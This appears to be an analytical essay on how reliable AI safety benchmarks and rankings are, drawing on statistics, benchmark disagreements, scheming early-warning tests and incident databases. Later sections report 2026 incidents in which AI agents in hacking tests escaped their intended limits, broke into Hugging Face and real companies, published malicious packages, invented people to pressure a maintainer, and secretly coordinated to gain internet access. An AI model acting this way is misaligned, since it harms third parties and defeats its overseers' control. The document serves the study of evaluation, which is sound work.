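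A forecast that is right to within a factor of ten may be enough to decide whether a model needs more protection, but probably not to rank models whose risks are similar. These experiments usually measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes less computation to estimate than the chance of useful instructions. Forecasts were similarly accurate in a smaller experiment that looked for the keyword anywhere in the model's full answers.

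The larger tests stood in for real use, and their questions came from the same source as the smaller tests' questions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people's questions change, though they note that attackers may adapt to each model. In OpenAI's data, replacing one period's conversations with another's nearly doubled GPT-5.1's rate of hateful replies.

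## How reliable the top and the middle of a safety ranking are

Someone who judges evaluations by their top pick can argue that the data can't support a full ranking, because the riskiest model usually stands out and the order of the rest is mostly noise. A supporter of full rankings can reply that the noise evens out over many pairs of models. Both claims depend on how precise current evaluations are, which researchers can measure without waiting for incidents. They can resample the test questions, or give the same models another test, and see how much the order changes.

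### A clear leader and a crowded top

Suppose a model passes a share p of n tasks. The standard error of that share, which is the typical size of the error due to luck in the choice of tasks, is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

With 200 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of a model's score is about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5 points if their errors are independent.

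In an invented example, six models have true success rates of 70%, 50%, 48%, 46%, 44% and 20% on a hacking test with 200 tasks. The leader is 20 points ahead, or about four standard errors, so it will almost never lose first place. The next four models are each two points apart, or 0.4 standard errors, so any two neighbours among them will come out in the wrong order about 34% of the time. In the second row of the table, the leader's true rate is 52% and the other rates are the same.

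| True success rates (%) | Riskiest model comes first | Whole order correct | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 50, 48, 46, 44, 20 | over 99.9% | 19% | 0.79 |
| 52, 50, 48, 46, 44, 20 | 55% | 9% | 0.69 |

The test is equally precise in both rows, but when the leader is only two points ahead, the test's top pick is little better than a coin toss. The average rank correlation falls much less, which supports the reply that noise evens out. Still, even an evaluator who measured exactly the right thing would rarely get the whole order right.

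In practice, models usually face the same tasks, which makes comparisons more precise. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that turns records of real use into tests for AI agents, and compares nine models on 107 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of the time, 4.2 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers redrew the tests at random 5,000 times, Opus came first in 99.9% of the draws. They could not reliably rank neighbouring models within second to fifth place, or within sixth to ninth, but the first group clearly outperformed the second.

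The 95% interval for the lead of the top score over the second is 1.7 to 6.6 points, even though the intervals for the two scores overlap (28.7% to 38.2% and 24.8% to 34.0%). A hard set of tests lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out in the difference between them. The interval for the lead implies a standard error of about 1.25 points, compared with 3.4 if the errors had been independent. Someone who only checks whether the intervals overlap will therefore dismiss some sound rankings.

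Several models are nearly tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test on which Dong and colleagues could not separate the top ten agents. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, redrew its tasks in the same way for 173 models. Two models shared the lead with 79.2%, but had only a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first in a new draw. The third-placed model had a 26.4% chance, and 13 models belonged to the leading tier. Each draw contained 268 tasks instead of the full 500. Using smaller draws is a standard way to handle near-ties, but it probably overstates the uncertainty if the leaders really do differ. Several models shared the leading tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks the paper examined.

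When the lead is narrow, the leader's score is also likely to be too high, because the top model was probably lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The same effect makes scores at the bottom of a list too low. On a danger test, the model with the lowest score is on average somewhat more dangerous than it looks, which matters to a hospital choosing the safest model. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

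Rankings based on votes can depend on very few of them. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found two votes, out of 57,477, whose removal changed the leader, and three whose removal changed which models were in the top five. In the two votes that changed the leader when removed, the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. These losses counted heavily because the site's scoring method gives most weight to unexpected results.

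Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result is better evidence that the top two models were nearly tied than that the votes were unreliable. MT-bench's ranking was much harder to overturn, even though it had far fewer votes. It compares six models on 80 carefully written questions, and changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.74%). Huang and colleagues found that two models were easier to swap when their scores were closer, as the standard errors would suggest.

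### When tests disagree about the worst model

Adding tasks to a test can separate models with close scores, but it can't settle which ranking is right when two tests rank models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit by Youting Wang and colleagues, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' work and decides whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent hides instructions in the data an agent reads and records whether the agent follows them. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but the audit ran it on only five models.

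Eighteen models had usable results on the other three benchmarks. The table shows five of these models, and a higher score means a safer model. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model judged harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (lowest of 18) | 0.32 | 0.89 (highest) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (highest) | 0.87 | 0.77 |
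| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 (highest) | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 (lowest) | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 (joint lowest) |

A different model ranks last on each benchmark, and the model that ranks last on R-Judge is the safest on AgentHarm. Luck in the choice of questions can't explain this, because when Wang and colleagues redrew the questions within each benchmark, the new rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. A model in the safest quarter stayed there in 79% to 90% of the draws. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so their rankings can differ without any of them being wrong.

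This audit also produced the correlation of −0.64, between R-Judge and AgentHarm, that disappeared when the panel grew from seven models to 18. Wang and colleagues then repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random. A quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as two unrelated rankings would produce. Even with the full panel, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation from +0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

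The choice of score also affects the ranking. R-Judge's official score is F1, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini, which wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records, scored 0.702. A model's official rank therefore depends partly on how readily it answers "unsafe".

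Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found a similar disagreement among four benchmarks' rankings of 12 newer models. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical orders. The four rankings had a W of 0.10, below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average.

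Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, with a score of 74%, where higher is less safe. The next model, Kimi K2.5, scored 20%. With 50 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so Grok's lead is more than six standard errors. Kimi was only half a standard error above the next model. People who favor judging evaluations by which model they identify as riskiest expect this pattern of one clear outlier and an uncertain middle. But on AgentDojo, Grok was the safest of the 12 models. The gap on AgentHarm shows that Grok would probably also be the least safe on another sample of AgentHarm tasks, but it doesn't show that Grok would be the least safe on a different test.

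InjecAgent could hardly rank the models, because ten of the 12 scored zero. On AgentDojo, three models shared the worst possible score of 100%, so ties can occur at either end of a ranking.

### Five tests with a shared idea of harm

Tests that aim to measure the same harm should agree more closely. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) chose five benchmarks that all base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, an AI judge with its own instructions. The researchers collected answers from 13 open models to all five sets of prompts and marked every answer with all five scorers.

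Khan and Hadfield-Menell left one scorer out when they ranked the models because it marked almost everything as unsafe. Across the other combinations, the ends of the ranking changed little. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models altered to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The six most stable models, including these three, each had a standard deviation in rank of at most 0.78 places.

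The middle of the ranking was much less stable. Seven models had average places between 5.9 and 10.5, with standard deviations from 1.30 to 2.57 places. The three least stable were models trained further for finance or medicine, and one of the finance models ranged over nine places.

This is good evidence for trusting only the ends of the ranking, but two features of the comparison made that result more likely. Models altered to stop refusing are extreme by design, and a set of ordinary commercial models might not contain any that differ so much from the rest. A model at either end of a ranking can also move in only one direction, so its rank tends to vary less even when its score is just as uncertain.

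Changing the scorer usually changed a model's share of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did. The typical standard deviation in that share was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 points across sets of prompts, although with only 13 models the difference is only suggestive. On one set of prompts, one scorer marked about 45% of the answers as unsafe and another marked about 12% of the same answers. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that rankings on ordinary knowledge tests varied more between subjects than between wordings of the prompts. Rewording the prompts therefore checks only a small part of what could change a ranking.

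Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Judges disagreed most about answers that explained how something harmful works without giving instructions. A full ranking may therefore be reasonable for only some harms, though none of the ten categories in this comparison covered biological weapons.

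Averaging several tests into one safety score doesn't clearly make a ranking reliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six leading models on four safety benchmarks. The combined score had an estimated reliability of 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models are too few to tell whether the combined score is nearly useless or very good.

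The way a company sets up a model can also change its score. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, one set-up split each question into smaller jobs for several copies of the model. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each set-up separately. A safety ranking therefore applies to models in a particular set-up.

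### Rankings that mostly follow general capability

Two safety rankings can agree closely because both depend on how capable the models are. This may partly explain why the WildChat and Petri rankings matched so well.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check how closely safety scores track general capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for 71% of the variation among the models, as a general capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after arranging all the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

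| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the same work, says that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

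A ranking on ETHICS or TruthfulQA would probably be stable, since different measures of capability tend to agree, but that stability would be little evidence about safety. Scores on a dangerous capability test, such as a test of hacking skill, should by contrast rise with general ability, so a high correlation isn't a fault in itself. But if the hacking test ranks models exactly as a general leaderboard does, its ranking adds no new information. An evaluator who wants credit for a full ranking should therefore show that it predicts harm better than a general capability score does.

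Wang and colleagues ranked 19 models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, after they accounted for similarities between models from the same developer. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement was to be expected, but general capability doesn't explain the remaining correlation.

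In the same study, models with similar capability differed greatly in how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided them 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%, so a capability score could not have ranked these three usefully. The correlation between capability and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44 among the original 21 models but −0.16 among 40. A correction for capability based on one set of models may therefore be wrong for another.

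Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may be one reason Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models in the audit, had the best score. Shaik, Li and Luo found in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a study of 26 small models, that AI judges often gave half marks to answers that were neither harmful nor a refusal. These answers were more common when a model's writing was poor, and the ranking changed considerably depending on how the researchers counted them.

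Counting failures as safe isn't always a mistake when predicting near-term incidents, because a model that can't do harm is safe in practice. But better tools or further training could make the same model capable, and the score doesn't indicate what it would do then.

### Early-warning tests and what they missed

A test can also rank models poorly because it is too hard. Apollo Research, the outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found this when it checked its own early-warning tests. In May 2024 it had built tests of two abilities it thought a model would need for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. The two abilities were reasoning about itself and keeping track of what someone else knows. That December it released tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025)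 compares the two sets on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model.

Each test came in easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model received. In one early-warning test, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked. The easy version explained the filter and gave the location of the list of blocked words. The hard version gave no hint, so the model had to notice that something was changing its output.

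Apollo Research first looked for a pair of thresholds, one for early warning and one for scheming, that would have worked as an alarm. A miss was a model that stayed below the early-warning threshold but passed the scheming threshold. The researchers tried ten thresholds on each test at each level of difficulty. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because almost no model could reach the scheming threshold. The researchers had hoped to find no misses where the early-warning threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, but they found misses at many of those settings.

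They then used a straight line to predict each model's scheming score from its early-warning score. The predictions were poor overall. The easy early-warning tests were somewhat useful for predicting the easy scheming tests, but the hard ones were useless or misleading.

Apollo Research's explanation is that the hard early-warning tests often depended on one unexpected insight. Even very capable models often didn't check whether something was altering their output, so they scored zero. The hard versions therefore ranked strong and weak models together at the bottom, while the hints in the easy versions revealed differences in ability.

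At the easy and medium levels, models mostly scored higher on the early-warning tests than on the scheming tests, as they should if the tests are to give advance warning. At the hard level they did not, so a model could show signs of scheming before the early-warning tests flagged it.

The predictions may also have been poor because the scheming scores were less closely related to general capability. General capability had a correlation of 0.82 with the early-warning scores but only 0.41 with the scheming scores, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. Apollo Research notes that its scheming tests measure a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so a test of ability alone could not have fully predicted the scheming scores.

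Apollo Research calls its analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. The comparison favored the early-warning tests in one respect, because the researchers fitted their lines after seeing the scheming results. Even so, they judged the predictions clearly inadequate for high-stakes decisions. They recommend testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, and using early-warning tests only when direct testing isn't possible.

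## Whether incident records can show which evaluation was right

Every way of scoring an evaluation requires a record of what happened afterwards. For AI models that record is incomplete, especially for the models that evaluators warn about most, because companies often respond to a warning by adding safeguards or not releasing the model.

### What the databases count

The best-known incident totals come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI causing harm. It recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026).

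The number of recorded incidents has grown by more than 55% a year, but *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may be because people are using AI more or journalists are writing about it more, not because each use has become more dangerous. The database relies on the press, so it misses many minor events. Reports can also be slow. The 75 self-driving car incidents in the study took an average of 170 days to be reported. With a delay that long, a developer could replace a chatbot before an incident involving it is reported.

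An evaluator also needs to know which model was involved, but there appears to be no published figure for how often database entries name one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and describes three in detail. Those three involved an app that makes fake nude images, a companion chatbot and a school's weapons detector. The descriptions identify the kind of product, and in one case the company, but none gives the version of the underlying model.

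Jiao and colleagues also found that harm appeared most often alongside misuse, poor oversight or a badly chosen setting, rather than a defect in the model. If that is right, even a perfect test of models would predict only some of the recorded incidents. They treat the finding as provisional because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong.

Official reports may eventually be more complete. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had passed reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI. California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. It provides for annual public summaries from January 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so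 outsiders won't be able to match incidents to models. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to national regulators.

A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The best-documented incidents of 2026 all happened during testing.

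### Incidents per use

Adjusting for exposure can reverse the whole order of the models, as in this invented example.

| Model | Sessions | Recorded incidents | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 million | 100 | 0.2 |
| Y | 50 million | 30 | 0.6 |
| Z | 2 million | 6 | 3.0 |

An evaluation that ranked the models Z, Y, X from most to least dangerous would have a rank correlation of +1 with the incident rates and −1 with the incident counts. Its top pick, Z, has the highest incident rate but the fewest incidents.

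Dividing incidents by use does not correct for differences in reporting. Z's recorded rate is 15 times X's, but the true rates would be equal if Z's incidents were 15 times as likely to reach the database. That could happen if Z's developer searched its logs and published what it found while X's developer did neither.

In 2026, several groups tried to adjust incident counts for how much the AI was used. Abraham and colleagues had good data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and the state records the miles driven. For deepfakes they had to use GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software projects. They added up the stars of eight popular projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars don't measure how many deepfakes people made with a project. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone could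 not determine the risk. They recommend that experts use such models to judge whether a type of harm is, for example, rare, expanding or endemic. That may help a government decide when to act, but it doesn't compare one AI model with another.

Insurers have a more direct interest in rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) plots the ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI and checks how the result changes when one or two data series are left out. Because this ratio covers the whole field, it can show a trend but can't rank models. The paper also proposes that insurers pool their incident data and work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. That would be more useful for ranking models, since the combined records could supply both the incident counts and the usage figures needed to calculate rates.

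Trout and colleagues expect loss records to go out of date quickly because the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They suggest that insurers use evaluation scores when setting prices. This is sensible if insurers have nothing better, but they would be relying on the evaluations before anyone has checked them against losses.

Another approach starts from the test result. Yu and colleagues, for example, weight unrefused requests by how common each type of request is. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but by their formula, in every million messages people would send about 11 self-harm requests that Haiku didn't refuse and about 69 hateful ones. Turning these estimates into risk would also require a measure of severity, and only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks in the review distinguish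 between levels of severity.

### The attacks of July 2026

Investigators know which models acted in several incidents from July 2026. In the first, AI agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

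Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

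Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

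AISI's figures are especially useful because they include the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 |
| Runs with at least one | 9 | 1 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 3% |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to such actions, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten affected runs would have been less than 2%. The evidence that Mythos 5 was worse is weaker than that figure suggests.

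The size of the gap also depends on what is counted. Felony Bench, a tongue-in-cheek online tally of AI agents' offences, counts AISI's 19 actions as four offences for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. Its overall totals are eight each for Anthropic and OpenAI, one for Meta, and zero for Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. It counts the break-in at Hugging Face as one offence, although *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites a figure of about 700 agents taking part.

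Felony Bench gives no figures for how much each company tests its models or how hard it looks for incidents, and both could vary widely. Anthropic discovered its cases only by searching, and the first two victims it contacted had noticed nothing. A company with a score of zero may have safer models, or it may not have looked for incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents from this period, warn that they could study only those that had been disclosed.

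### What earlier tests had said

No one has published a comparison of these models' earlier safety scores with their behavior in July. The available evidence is too fragmentary to rank the models.

Anthropic says its audits of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had seen milder forms in other models, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. But it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

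Before release, OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol had predicted that the model would misbehave more often than its predecessor, though still at a low rate. That was a warning about the right model, but not about this kind of attack. AISI had also tested frontier models for cheating, and The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that all of them cheated. That result correctly warned of a general problem, but it doesn't identify the riskiest model.

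People watching OpenAI's research model had a different sort of warning, which was better evidence than any test score. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not allowed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, and they decided the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

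Anthropic's evaluations are also hard to judge by a danger threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's report, observes that Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for offensive hacking. Anthropic therefore could not have placed Mythos 5 on the right or wrong side of one.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Like AISI's result, this makes Mythos 5 look unusually bad, but Anthropic designed the test to reproduce something that had already happened. The 30% figures are more interesting as forecasts, because nobody yet knows how those two models will behave in a real case.

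Even a known outcome can mislead. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the research model, had stopped on its own. In September, it reported that when it reran that model from different points in the same incident, the model usually went on attacking. An evaluator who had ranked it as the safest of the three would have seemed right mainly by luck.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The cause matters because it is fair to blame an evaluator for failing to predict recklessness, but not for failing to predict that someone would leave a network connection open.

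### Warnings that erase their own evidence

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving it may have prevented serious harm, or the tests may have been too pessimistic. The public incident record will be the same in both cases, because the public never used the model. There will also be no further outcomes for the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July.

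Incident records are subject to what statisticians call the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Researchers can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not what a jailed one would have done if released. With AI models, companies often release a flagged model with extra safeguards, so researchers can see an outcome, but the safeguards have altered it.

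The invented evaluation T shows how much this can matter. It correctly gave 20 models a 40% chance of a serious incident and 80 others a 2.5% chance. The table assumes that companies act only on the 20 riskier models.

| | Nobody acts | Safeguards prevent three quarters of incidents | Companies withhold flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents among the 20 flagged | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Incidents among the other 80 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
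| Apparent false alarms | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| T's Brier score | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.020 |

T is equally good in all three columns, but its AUC falls below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its Brier score improves because there are fewer incidents and most of its forecasts are low. However, the score from forecasting the base rate improves much more, so T goes from 25% better than that forecast to more than twice as bad.

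Incident records are least useful for judging evaluators by the riskiest model, since a company is more likely to act on that model than on any other. An evaluator whose top picks all stayed in the laboratory would appear to have been wrong every time. With a danger threshold, misses remain visible because nobody acted on the models that passed, but hits can't be distinguished from false alarms. Comparing evaluators by misses alone would favor whoever flagged every model.

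A full ranking is less affected, because incident records can still fairly test the order among the 80 unflagged models, and the order among flagged models if their safeguards are all equally effective. Only comparisons between the two groups are unreliable, though those are usually the ones a regulator cares about. The probabilities for unflagged models can also be scored as usual.

For court decisions, Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. They start with the defendants a lenient judge released and remove those with the highest risk scores from an algorithm, until the number left matches a stricter judge's. They then check whether the remaining defendants committed less crime than those the stricter judge released. This works if both judges see similar defendants. One could try it with a lenient and a cautious AI developer, but each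 builds its own models, so the cases would not be comparable.

Stated probabilities can also change the outcomes they predict, a difficulty that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose that a model has a 40% chance of an incident without extra safeguards and a 10% chance with them, and that its developer adds them only if the evaluator states more than 20%. Any forecast above 20% then lowers the risk to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no forecast matches the risk that results from it.

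Honesty also doesn't guarantee the best expected Brier score here. The evaluator gets that score by stating just over 20%, which is neither of the true risks. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if it is still the best one for the outcomes it brings about. If the developer's threshold were 4%, a forecast of 10% would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating a forecast leads to a stable one when outcomes respond smoothly and not too strongly, but this proof doesn't cover a danger threshold, which makes the response sudden.

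The simplest remedy is to ask for two probabilities, one with specified safeguards and one without, and to score only the one that applies. In the example, the evaluator would state 10% with safeguards and 40% without, and would have no reason to misstate either. T would have stated 10% for its 20 flagged models with safeguards, matching the outcome in the middle column. The higher probability would remain untested, but the evaluator would no longer score worse because a developer acted on its warning.

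### Attackers who settle for a cheaper model

Capability tests can also look wrong because attackers don't use the most capable model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The Centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack.

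This choice can make sense. Suppose the best closed model would succeed at 40% of attempted break-ins, but its safeguards let only 5% of attempts go ahead. An attacker using it would then succeed 2% of the time. With an open model that has a 15% success rate and no working safeguards, the attacker would succeed over seven times as often, and the model would probably be cheaper. Most incidents would therefore involve the open model, though it is less than half as capable.

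An evaluation that named the closed model as the most capable would be correct about capability but wrong about where the incidents occurred. That error is a fair criticism if the evaluator claimed to predict incidents. The closed model's clean record doesn't show that its capability was harmless, because the record depends on the safeguards.

The records are also worst for open models. People can run these models on their own computers, so the developers have no logs of how much people use them or for what. A victim may never learn which model the attacker used. If companies that run closed models search their logs and publish what they find, closed models could appear to cause more harm than the open ones that attackers prefer.

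### Outcomes that come sooner

One answer is to count near misses, as Wei and Heim do. The malicious code that the maintainer rejected is an example. AISI says in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. How dangerous a model is doesn't depend on whether the maintainer is careful, so an evaluator's score shouldn't either.

Near misses are useful only if people report them. Aviation has a voluntary reporting system, which NASA runs instead of the regulator, partly to guarantee anonymity. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because fear of punishment discourages reports. Reports can be used to judge evaluations only if they include the model's name and version, which a company may not want to give. A system could record the model and keep the reporter's identity secret,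 but with only a few large developers, the model's name would often reveal the company.

Rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use, like those OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4, provide far more data. They are good evidence about common faults, but extending them to catastrophic faults is a guess. Simulated incidents can cover rarer situations, although Anthropic cautions that "simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones". In its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

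Staged release would let developers observe real outcomes from models they might otherwise withhold. A developer could give a flagged model to a small group of users, watch closely and expand access if nothing went wrong. If 100,000 monitored sessions passed without an incident, the developer could be 95% confident that the incident rate for such users was below about 3 in 100,000. Monitoring could reveal a model's tendency to cheat or exceed its instructions, but it would show much less about misuse, because the developer would presumably choose trustworthy users first.

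The most convincing reply is to compare models under equal safeguards. OpenAI found that running a model in its production set-up could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. With an effect that large, comparing a model that has safeguards with one that doesn't mostly measures the safeguards. AISI turned off the cyber filters for the models it tested and gave them the same kind of challenge, so its 21% and 3% are a fairer comparison than the Felony Bench totals.

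AISI's results were so informative partly because the agents could reach real people. The institute is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and its testers will have to justify any internet access. These changes are clearly right given what happened, but they mean future comparisons will have to rely more on simulations, which the models may recognise.
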